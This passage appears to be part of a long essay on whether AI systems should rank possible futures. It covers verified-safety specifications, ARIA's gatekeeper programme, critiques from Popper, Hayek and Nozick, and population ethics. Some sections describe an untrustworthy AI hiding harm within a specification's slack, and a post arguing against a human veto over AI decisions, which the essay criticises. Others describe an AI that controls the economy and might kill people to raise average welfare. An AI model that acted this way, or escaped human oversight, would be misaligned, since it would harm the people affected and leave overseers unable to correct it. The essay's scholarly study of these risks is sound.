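*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) replaces the welfare score with a specification, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A specification for farm policy might be that the chance of a food shortage in any region over the next twenty years stays below 1 in 1,000. A world model describes what each plan could lead to. A verifier uses the model to check whether a plan meets the specification, and supplies a proof that others can inspect, or at least an upper limit on the probability of failure. If the plan passes, it doesn't matter how the AI system found it or whether anyone understands that system.

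Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be possible to satisfy the specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so it can include a score only if the score has an upper limit. A total of everyone's welfare has no upper limit, so the specification can't include it. The specification could instead require a plan to keep the risk of shortage below 1 in 1,000. Once a plan does that, there is no benefit in searching for one that reduces the risk further.

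Dalrymple and colleagues take engineering as their precedent. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. But people, unlike bridges, change their behaviour when someone publishes a model of it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model could instead list everything people might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier could check the plan against each possibility. This makes the proof more trustworthy but much harder to get. For example, a tax that works unless most people evade it would fail the check if the model includes that possibility.

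Many readers will doubt that anyone could model the world well enough for such proofs to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This guarantee is weaker for longer plans. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000, the length of one run of the simulated economy.

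They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. That may be right, but people may not be able to check a model that an AI system can use. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets others see those assumptions.

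### The state of the work in 2026

The largest effort to build these tools is a £59 million programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple, began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

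The programme has since narrowed and now concentrates on cybersecurity, with work running until the end of 2027. Dalrymple stopped its machine-learning part just before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning part went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

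ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, according to its web page. Existing projects of this kind continue. In one, a team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

The success Ammann cites is in software. In an earlier American programme, components with formal proofs withstood long attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. She lists climate and macroeconomic models among possible later uses, but proofs about those models might have to establish "consistency" instead of correctness, and a consistent model of an economy can still make wrong predictions.

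Dalrymple's earlier plan, the open agency architecture, was much closer to choosing a future by search. Many people would help to build a model of the world and say what they wanted from the results. AI systems would then look for plans, and people would carry out a plan only after a check that it stayed within agreed limits. The architecture assumed that the world would coordinate on using AI safely. The show notes to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, report that Dalrymple no longer expects this, mainly because of China's efforts to make its own advanced chips.

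He still defends the engineering. In the interview he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they put it in the right container. The AI works in isolation on a piece of software and proves that the software meets certain criteria, and only the software leaves the container. But Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying in January 2026 that a full science of reliable AI is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure".

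### Arbitrary limits, lost gains and wrong specifications

People who prefer to maximise object that any threshold is arbitrary. In the table of four models, with a threshold of 45, Steady and Cautious pass in every model and Bold fails in one. With a threshold of 60, Bold and Steady each pass in three models and Cautious passes in none. The same objection applies to a quantiliser's $q$. But a welfare score also involves arbitrary choices, such as how much extra weight to give the badly off. A threshold can also refer to something outside the calculation, and Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

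How much good a looser rule gives up depends on how far the best policy is ahead of the others. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the policies chosen by a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ still average 95. But suppose one policy in 1,000 would end poverty and the rest would change little. With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser has a one in ten chance of choosing that policy, the same chance it had of choosing the hidden disaster. It has no way to distinguish a breakthrough from an error, so it limits the chance of choosing either. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which is more common at the top of the ranking.

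Specifications can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so a precise version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI system believes is harmful, but then someone would have to find out what the system believes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or measurable proxies for concepts such as harm. Proxies bring back some of the original problem, since a plan could keep a river clean enough to satisfy a specification by sending the waste somewhere the specification doesn't cover. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and their assumptions, and she wants the people affected to have a say in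 writing them.

Many plans usually meet even a correct specification. SatisfIA's designers welcome the freedom to choose among them because the agent can use it to be careful. But if the AI system doing the search is untrustworthy, it could use the same freedom to pick a plan that hides something harmful. One remedy, described in the introduction to the Cognitive Revolution interview, is to add tiebreakers, perhaps fifty of them, until only one answer is correct. This brings back ranking, but only among plans that already meet the specification.

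## The case against choosing a future from a ranked list

Somebody runs the search on everyone else's behalf, whether it produces a policy drawn from the top 5 per cent or a plan with a proof attached. Some critics would object to this even if the welfare score were exactly right. Their best-known arguments date from the 1940s and the 1970s and were about planning by a government office rather than a program.

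### Blueprints for a whole society

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that rational politics starts with a blueprint of the ideal society, a view he attributed to Plato and Marx, among others. He argued that rebuilding a society disrupts many lives for a long time. Leaders who dealt with every complaint would never finish, so they would need the power to ignore complaints. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 essay in the magazine Partisan Review, quotes his conclusion that such a blueprint demands "a strong centralized rule of a few".

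The few who choose a future also need successors who agree with them. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) shows how long large plans can take with the example of London's Elizabeth Line, a single 42-kilometre railway based on ideas from 1919 that opened in 2022. A plan for a whole society would outlast many leaders, and any of them could undo the previous leader's work. A computer search might make this worse, since a new leader could change the weights in the score and get a different best future the same day.

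Popper preferred "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers look for the most urgent evils and try a limited remedy, such as unemployment insurance, for each. They can then see whether the remedy worked, and a mistake damages one institution instead of all of them. If people agree on which evils are urgent, they can make progress democratically without first agreeing on an ideal.

Alexander accepts much of this but thinks that small steps can leave a society stuck. Suppose a town has a welfare score of 50. Building trams would lower it to 45, because few people live near the stops, and allowing taller housing would lower it to 40, because the roads would jam. Doing both would raise it to 70. A reformer who judged each proposal separately would reject both. The town is at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger change would make them better.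 Alexander therefore recommends tackling connected problems together, as Franklin Roosevelt did in the New Deal, and accepts that life may get worse before it gets better. Snower's best path for food and pollution likewise puts the largest sacrifice at the start.

A follower of Popper could still try the trams and the housing together in one district. A solution to Snower's problem can't be tried in one district, because the whole world shares one stock of pollution. A government that makes things worse on purpose also needs a reason to expect an improvement later, and a world model might provide one.

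### Knowledge that planners don't have

Popper also claimed that planners could not have the knowledge they needed, because knowledge comes from experience and nobody had enough experience of planning on that scale. Alexander points out that people could get the experience by trying, but he thinks the Soviet Union's attempt showed that Popper was right. Soviet planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make. If the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make the other 200. Someone on the spot could see that the wood had better uses, but no central office could list in advance every case where people should depart from the plan.

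The economist Friedrich Hayek explained the difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends on facts about particular times and places, such as which ship is half empty this week, and millions of people each know only some of them. Market prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

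Prices do this only if they come from people's buying and selling. Alexander writes that Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957 that Soviet chandeliers were becoming dangerously heavy because the planners measured success by the raw materials used. His remedy was to give things prices, but the planners would set them.

Computers can now collect far more local knowledge than Soviet planners could. Hayek's later work suggests that this may not be enough, because it describes competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. A baker may not know what she would charge to open on Sundays until somebody asks her. No database can hold her answer beforehand, although a world model could guess it.

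This is a serious objection to a search that specifies what everyone will make and do. It matters much less for the planner in the AI Economist, which sets seven tax rates and lets the agents decide what to build and trade.

People also differ in what they notice. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, describes a public controversy in which one person sees a safety risk and another a civil-rights issue. Takahashi calls such differences "distributed error detection" and wants AI to mediate between viewpoints instead of optimising on everyone's behalf. A single score can measure only the kinds of harm its designers thought to include.

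### Design devices and filter devices

The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that there is one best society. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), an introduction to his ideas, quotes his remark that the world he would most like "will not be precisely the one you would choose". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he therefore asks what utopia would be like if everyone could choose. In his thought experiment, you can create any world you like, but its inhabitants may leave for worlds they imagine, and the inhabitants of those worlds may do the same. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in, so no group in a stable world would all be better off living on their own.

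A world with a high score can fail this test. Suppose nine people, each at a welfare of 9, serve a tenth who is at 30, for a total of 111. Without him, they would each be at 10 and he would be at 5, for a total of 95. The total is higher if they stay together, but the nine would leave. If welfare could be handed over like money, the tenth person could persuade them to stay by giving each of them slightly more than 1. The right to leave would then change how welfare is distributed, but the total would remain 111.

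Nozick notes that a creator could cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to be slaves in his world, and so would never leave. He therefore forbids designing people in ways that the creator knows will make them prefer his world. A search over policies for education or culture might need a similar rule, because it could raise a score based on satisfaction by changing what people want.

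Nozick distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good society in the real world. With a design device, people work out a description of the best society. He compares this to cavemen trying to decide what the best possible society will be for all time. With a filter device, people start from many alternatives and eliminate the bad ones. This takes less knowledge, because they only have to recognise what they don't want.

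Nozick says that a planning team that compares many societies on paper is still a design team, because ideas must be tried out "and not merely simulated on a computer". This objection applies to a computer search, even though it generates and eliminates candidates as a filter does. In Nozick's own filter, people live in real communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. People get better ideas for new communities from the ones that survive, much as the AI Economist's planner learns to propose better taxes. But the planner abandons a tax because its score is low, whereas one of Nozick's communities fails because people leave it.

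So the search works by filtering, but it affects people as a design device would, because they receive one finished plan. It could become part of a real filter if it produced many proposals for volunteers to try.

The kind of specification Dalrymple and colleagues propose also has the advantage Nozick saw in filters, because the people writing it need to know only what to forbid. But Nozick doubted that anyone could program all the exceptions in advance. He admitted that this doesn't prove each person should judge for themselves, since courts also decide individual cases the rules didn't foresee.

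His filter has practical limits. Moving is expensive, children don't choose where they grow up, and communities that share one atmosphere can't each try out a different climate.

### Rights against a higher total

A search for the highest total welfare could favor a future that replaces people altogether. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) imagines a system that could use the resources needed for a hundred happy humans to support a million much happier beings. Barrington argues that "a small number of engineers do not have the right" to build technology that would destroy people's lives and communities. We also don't let elected officials do whatever they expect to produce the most value, so the builders of technology that affects everyone should plausibly face limits too.

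The engineers could instead try to protect people by making the system believe, falsely, that some group of humans is worth more than any number of happier beings. Barrington expects this to backfire. A capable system would look for a reason why those humans are worth more, might decide that the reason is their human DNA, and could then replace people with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. Barrington would leave the system's beliefs about value alone and forbid certain actions absolutely.

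Such a ban has to allow for risk, because even driving to a shop might kill someone. In Barrington's model, the system calculates how far each option is expected to violate its duties and rounds the result. It picks the option with the smallest rounded violation and uses expected value only to break ties. Suppose it counts one point for each person it kills and rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1 in 100 chance of killing one person counts as 0.01, which rounds to zero, so the benefits can justify it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a thousand people counts as 1, and no benefit can justify it if a safe option exists. If the system instead ignored small probabilities, it would dismiss the second risk more readily than the first.

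Rounding becomes awkward when applied to a whole society. A road-building programme for 50 million people will probably cause more than a tenth of a death. If those deaths count as killings, the system would choose between programmes almost entirely by the number of deaths. The government could avoid this by counting only deliberate killings or by rounding more coarsely. Barrington does let the unit of rounding depend on the context, but then somebody has to choose the unit.

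The model also breaks a principle equivalent to independence, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber. It has 100 chambers and one bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, but not pulling it would lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, so if he knew where the bullet was, he should not pull the trigger, whichever chamber it was in. Because he doesn't know, the model rounds the 1 per cent risk of killing her to zero, the expected lives saved break the tie, and he should pull it. Barrington argues that such systems would still not behave irrationally. Someone who finds Ronnie's instructions absurd has a reason to go back to expected welfare.

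### Who can refuse, and who can change course

Someone must also have the authority to run the search. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a project that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board final authority over what the system should obey, including how to interpret or change its instructions. If the system's labour came to dominate the economy, the board might gradually become something like a world government. The power to change a welfare score would be similarly dangerous if governments had to follow its results.

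Outsiders can refuse a result only if they have some leverage. Forethought's essay notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry. Because chip factories take a long time to build, these countries would have substantial bargaining power early on.

The essay also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on definitive terms started after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the interim terms were temporary.

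A defender of ranking can reply that a good search would favour reversible policies anyway. Suppose an irreversible policy scores 60. A reversible one scores 55, but there is a 50 per cent chance that people will learn how to reach 80 instead. Its expected score is 67.5, so it ranks first. This reply works if the world model can predict what people might learn. But Jefferson wanted time limits because he thought the earth belongs to the living, so that enforcing a law beyond its term is "an act of force and not of right". On that view, people in 2080 are entitled to overturn a policy even if it was the best one.

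### Simulations that inform a discussion

People who reject ranked lists can still use simulations. In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) proposes simulating more democratic institutions to find out when they work and why they fail. One example is the citizens' assembly, in which a group of ordinary people deliberates on political questions. The model would cover how organisers choose the members, how they select and present the issues, and how the members decide. Another example is the democratic firm, such as a workers' cooperative, which would compete with conventional firms in a simulated economy.

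Oswald wants a safe way to test ideas that would be risky or slow to try in reality. Nozick would object that simulating an assembly isn't the same as trying one. But Oswald chose these two institutions partly because real examples exist, so researchers can compare the models with them. So far the proposal is only a research agenda, and Oswald finds that earlier simulations of alternative societies have produced few lessons for policy.

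Emergency planning offers more practical experience. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), researchers worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months and built a simulation of a graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents, each driven by a language model. The team knew about conventional evacuation models but didn't use them because it doubted that they captured the details of its work. It also didn't promise to act on the new simulation.

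Li and colleagues' simulations influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans, although the researchers did not try to forecast an emergency or rank the possible responses. They found that the team took the results seriously only when it could check the parts it cared about against reality, so they advise starting with scenarios that allow this. Even imperfect early versions were useful because they prompted the team to explain unwritten details about roles and relationships.

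*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets planners intervene while a simulation is running. They can reword an announcement, block an exit or add a fire, then watch how 12,278 agents respond and ask individual agents why they ran in a particular direction. Five emergency professionals tried it on three disaster scenarios. They mostly compared branches of the simulation instead of testing one fixed plan. When agents did something unexpected, they re-examined their own assumptions, and they found weaknesses in their plans that they had missed.

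This is a small trial in one setting, and the agents may not behave like people, so a weakness found in a simulation may not exist in a real crowd. The software also compares casualty rates across runs, so a manager in a hurry could choose the plan with the lowest figure. Whether the results inform the decision or determine it depends on how the organisation uses them. Li, Das and Shirado cite a related worry that concrete-looking simulations could make officials overconfident in speculation.

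### Is an unguided future any better?

Leaving the future to elections, markets and migration is also a choice, and it could turn out badly. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought's newsletter, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and revise their values in response to arguments.

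The pseudonymous author compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, decision-makers pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a fair mixture of reasonable values. In an unguided world, nobody steers by any particular set of values, much as now. The author guesses that a compromise world has less than 10 per cent of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10 per cent of the value of a compromise one. The author reasons that advanced technology could produce vast amounts of welfare, but only if people directed resources towards it, which they rarely do. Past societies also committed terrible wrongs that they considered normal. People today give almost no thought to the suffering of wild animals, and they might neglect digital minds in the same way.

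These guesses imply that an unguided world has less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. A gamble with a 2 per cent chance of the best world and a 98 per cent chance of a worthless one would then have a higher expected value than leaving the world unguided. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and asks for strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims and for a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. But the arithmetic shows that a very low opinion of human decision-making can justify very large risks.

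The proposal avoids some of the objections to ranked lists because the AI systems would keep revising their values instead of applying a fixed score. The post answers the objection about authority by arguing that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that digital minds may deserve votes. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. Governments could require the leading companies' systems to agree on a plan before carrying it out, to stop one company from imposing its values.

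The post also says that an early handover should be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This fits badly with its case against a human veto, which it compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The author expects people to reject the most important moral advice AI systems would give. If people could take power back, they would probably do so at that point. The chess comparison also assumes that we can tell who is better. We can in chess, because everyone agrees on who won, but there is no agreed test for whether a society has chosen the right values.

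The post's stronger point is that a welfare score can at least include those who can neither vote nor leave, whereas voting and migration protect them only if other people act on their behalf. Nozick gave the right to emigrate only to rational beings, so a wild animal has no such right in his model. A digital mind might have the right but be unable to leave a computer that somebody else owns.

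## Can one score rank worlds with different people in them?

Most of the people affected by a long-term policy haven't been born, and the policy helps to determine who they will be. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, so if a tax or a railway changes when couples meet, after some generations nearly everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Policies also change how many people there are. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) gives climate policy, health insurance and education subsidies as examples. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, quoted in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020), asked whether society should aim for total wellbeing, average wellbeing or something else, and expected the answer to "make a great difference" to its conclusions.

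### When everyone exists anyway

Even with a fixed population, a score needs more information than each person's ranking of the options. Suppose Ann ranks three futures X, Y, Z from best to worst; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting can't rank the three futures.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following:

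- accept any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete ranking without cycles;
- put X above Y whenever everyone does;
- rank X against Y using only people's rankings of those two;
- avoid making one person a dictator.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that AI systems may escape this result because they may be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. If we know that Carol would lose far more in one future than Ann would gain, we can add up gains and losses. If we know only who is worse off than whom, we can still use the worst-off rule. Eckersley also mentions the need to give people an incentive to be honest, but Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone votes honestly.

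Adding different people's welfare into one score is difficult because it requires a common unit. Suppose one policy gives Ann 6 and Bob 2, and another gives Ann 3 and Bob 4. The first has the higher sum, 8 to 7. If we double every number on Bob's scale, the second has the higher sum, 11 to 10. Bob would make the same choices on either scale, even between gambles, so we can't find the right scale by watching him. For the same reason, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's welfare should get in the sum.

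Rescaling everyone's welfare so that their worst possible outcome is 0 and their best is 1 can favor one person over another who wants the same thing just as much. Suppose Ann and Bob want clean air equally. Bob wants nothing else, but Ann cares ten times as much about whether Mars ever had life as she does about clean air. Clean air would raise Bob's rescaled welfare by 1 and Ann's by only 1/11, so a world where only Bob has clean air would score higher than one where only Ann does.

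Government agencies rely on conventions to add up benefits to different people. In Eckersley's examples, the United States Environmental Protection Agency bases the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid risks, and Britain's National Health Service counts years of life weighted by their quality. These conventions don't show that a year of health is worth the same to everyone.

### When the number of people changes

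A score for populations of different sizes also needs a zero point for welfare. Adding 5 to everyone's welfare keeps worlds with equal populations in the same order, but it raises the total more in a larger world, so it can change how worlds of different sizes rank. Zero is usually set at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Spears and Budolfson describe such a life as no better than a life without experiences.

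For $n$ people with welfare $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the three best-known scores are

$$V_{\text{total}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,\qquad V_{\text{average}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,\qquad V_{\text{critical}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-c)$$

The critical level $c$ is the welfare a new person must exceed for their existence to improve the world. Variable-value views rank small populations roughly by total welfare and large ones roughly by average welfare. A simple version divides total welfare by $n+k$, where $n$ is the number of people and $k$ is a fixed number.

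World A has ten people at 8, and World B has thirty people at 4:

| Score | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | **120** |
| Average | **8** | 4 |
| Critical level, $c=1$ | 70 | **90** |
| Critical level, $c=2$ | 60 | 60 |
| Critical level, $c=3$ | **50** | 30 |
| Variable value, $k=10$ | **4** | 3 |
| Variable value, $k=100$ | 0.73 | **0.92** |

The critical-level ranking reverses at $c=2$, where $10(8-c)=30(4-c)$. A modeller who thinks a life at welfare level 1 is worth adding ranks World B higher, while one who sets $c$ at 3 ranks World A higher. Better predictions of either world wouldn't settle which modeller is right.

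### From good lives to barely good ones

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the main objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose $n$ people each have a high welfare $h$. A population of $m$ people at a tiny positive level $\varepsilon$ has a higher total whenever

$$m>\frac{nh}{\varepsilon}$$

If worlds are ranked by total welfare, a world with enough lives barely worth living ranks above a world with fewer people, however good their lives are. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It can arise even with small populations. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2025) compares ten people with decent lives, each at a welfare level of 10, with 101 people barely surviving in poverty, each at 1. The second group has the higher total, 101 to 100.

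Parfit also approached the conclusion by smaller steps. *Was lockdown life worth living?* retells a case in which he compares one population with another that is twice as large, where each person has about two-thirds as much wellbeing. People in the larger population have worse housing and more crowded schools, but their lives are still good. Each step raises total wellbeing by about a third. After twelve steps, the population is 4,096 times as large, and each person's welfare has fallen from 100 to about 0.8.

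People who don't care about totals can reach the same conclusion. Suppose twenty people at 1 are added to World A, while the first ten stay at 8. The newcomers have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything, so the addition doesn't seem to make the world worse. Moving to World B, where all thirty are at 4, then raises the total from 100 to 120, raises the average and removes the inequality. Anyone who accepts both steps has to rank B above A, and repeating them leads to a huge population with welfare just above zero. This is a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox.

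The average view blocks the first step, because adding people at 1 lowers the average. But Sakamoto gives an example in which this view has a worse result. Suppose ten people are at 10. Adding 100 people at 1 would reduce the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, would reduce it only to 9. The average is therefore higher if we add the person with the bad life. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

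Average welfare also depends on people whom no policy can affect. If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, a modeller would have to estimate how well medieval peasants fared before deciding whether having more people in 2100 would be good.

A critical level has similar problems. With $c=2$, adding 100 people at welfare 1 lowers the score by 100, but adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 12. Spears and Budolfson also point out that a critical level can rank a smaller, worse-off population above a larger, better-off one. With $c=2$, ten people at 0.1 score −19, and a thousand people at 1.5 score −500.

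Variable-value views may not be much of a compromise in practice. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, by Spears and Stefánsson, finds that two leading versions become nearly the same as the total view under plausible assumptions about the world's population, if adding good lives is acceptable in even a very mild case. The simple formula shows why this can happen. Suppose 100 billion people have lived, and adding a life at a tenth of their average welfare should count as an improvement. Then $k$ must be more than 900 billion, and with such a large $k$ the score ranks most realistic changes almost as the total does.

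### Arrhenius's theorem

These problems could be faults of particular formulas. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no formula can avoid all problems of this kind. His theorem has five conditions, given here in plain words:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
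- **General non-extreme priority.** For some number of people, keeping that many lives excellent is at least as good as making them all barely worth living so that one other person is slightly better off.
- **Non-elitism.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly makes things no worse if it raises enough worse-off people to the same new level.
- **Weak non-sadism.** There is some group of suffering people such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding that group.
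- **Weak quality addition.** Whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The total view breaks the last condition. A thousand people at 100 have a total of 100,000, but a thousand people at −100 plus slightly more than 20 million at 0.01 have a higher total. The average and critical-level views break weak non-sadism, since adding enough mediocre lives can lower either score more than adding a fixed group of terrible lives would. The worst-off rule breaks the second condition, because it ranks a world higher if the worst-off person is slightly better off, even if any number of excellent lives are ruined to achieve this.

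Every welfare score produces a ranking, so every score breaks at least one condition. Eckersley points out that learning the score from human judgements doesn't help. Any complete ranking the system learns has the same problem, and people's own judgements about pairs of worlds can be circular.

Some philosophers reject the conditions. Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems require a satisfactory theory to let gains for people who are doing well make up for someone else's negative welfare. In this theorem, the second condition requires this when the one person who could be slightly better off is suffering. Knutsson thinks such trades are wrong, so the theorems don't trouble him.

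The proof also assumes that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. We could deny this by holding that no number of barely worthwhile lives can match one excellent life. But a search that used this idea to compare risky policies would rank a tiny increase in the chance of one excellent life above any amount of ordinary welfare.

Sakamoto avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions with a score that adds two parts. The first is total welfare, possibly with extra weight for the badly off, rescaled to stay below a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of people's welfare, which is set to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. With a ceiling of 1, a world of ten people with welfare 2 scores between 2 and 3, while a world of a billion people with welfare 1,000 and one person with welfare zero scores at most 1.

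The real world has surely already contained someone whose life was at or below zero. One such life makes the second part of the score zero for every candidate future, so the score ranks futures by the total in its first part alone and again implies the repugnant conclusion.

### Does every view have a repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson similarly point out that the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion leaves out people who exist whatever we choose, although real choices always include such people, if only the dead. Suppose ten people with a welfare of −10 already exist. Adding ten people at 9 would raise the average to −0.5, while adding 10,000 people at one millionth would raise it to about −0.01. The average view therefore favours adding 10,000 lives barely worth living over ten excellent ones, while the total view favours adding the ten.

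They prove that a large class of scores, including the total, average and variable-value views, has implications of this kind. For the worst-off rule, critical levels and rank-discounted scores, they prove a looser result, in which tiny benefits can also go to people who already exist. Rank-discounted scores give each person less weight the more people are worse off than them. *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (Spears and Budolfson, 2019) shows how extreme these scores can be. If each person's weight is half that of the next worse-off person, the score can favour taking 100 from everyone above the fortieth-worst-off person, however many people that is, to give the second-worst-off person 0.1.

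They conclude that the repugnant conclusion can't be a reason to reject any particular view, because no plausible view avoids every instance of it. This inference is probably too hasty. The average view, unlike the total view, produces the repugnant conclusion only with a suitable background population, and it still seems reasonable to care how easily a view produces it. The Center for Reducing Suffering also replies that minimalist views, on which happiness can't offset suffering, avoid the worst versions. But a minimalist score would rank an empty world above a flourishing one that contained any suffering.

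The dispute may not matter for many decisions. A later version of *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* suggests that, given the facts about climate change, all the views may favour the same policy. The 2020 version raises the possibility that some view satisfies bounded versions of all the conditions, which may be enough for evaluating policies. Both points are more reassuring for a government choosing a carbon tax than for a search over centuries, which could reach populations far larger or happier than today's, where the scores differ most.

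### What an AI system would do with each score

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI system that has taken over the economy and maximises human welfare. The "p(doom)" of the title is the probability that AI leads to human extinction. Their general welfare score has one parameter for inequality and one for population size:

$$\int_0^\infty N^{\nu}e^{-\rho t}\,u\!\left(\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i^{\,\mu}\right]^{1/\mu}\right)M\,dt$$

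Here $N$ is the number of people alive at time $t$, $c_i$ is person $i$'s consumption, $u$ converts consumption into welfare, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $M$ is the probability that humanity has survived until then. The paper's printed formula omits the $1/N$ and so uses total consumption, but consumption per head fits its cases.

The parameter $\mu$ can be at most 1. At 1, only average consumption matters, and as $\mu$ falls the bracketed term moves towards the consumption of the worst-off person. The parameter $\nu$ runs from 0, where population size doesn't count, to 1, where it counts in full. If we multiply the average welfare in Worlds A and B by $N^{\nu}$, B scores higher than A when $\nu$ is above about 0.63.

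With both parameters at 1, the score is close to the total view. Growiec and Prettner expect the system to create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living, but this doesn't follow if it has a fixed amount of consumption to share out. In one of the cases they study, a person's welfare is $u=1-1/c$, where $c$ is consumption and $c=1$ is the least a person can survive on. Total welfare is then highest when everyone consumes twice that amount, which gives each person half of the greatest possible welfare. The repugnant conclusion is that a vast, barely happy population would be better than a small, happy one, which doesn't imply that such a population is the best use of limited resources.

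With $\mu=1$ and $\nu=0$, the system maximises the average, which favours a small population. Growiec and Prettner write that this "could mean anything from birth control policies to outright killing". Killing can raise this average because the average covers only the people alive at each moment. An average over whole lives would also count the years the victims lost.

If $\nu$ stays at 0 and $\mu$ falls without limit, only the worst-off person counts, and the system redistributes consumption until everyone consumes the same amount. It would also have a reason to keep the population small, since that leaves more for each person. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a system built to serve human welfare would use parameters that differ from the ones many people would choose, and that many of those people could fare badly as a result.

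### Beings who need less and enjoy more

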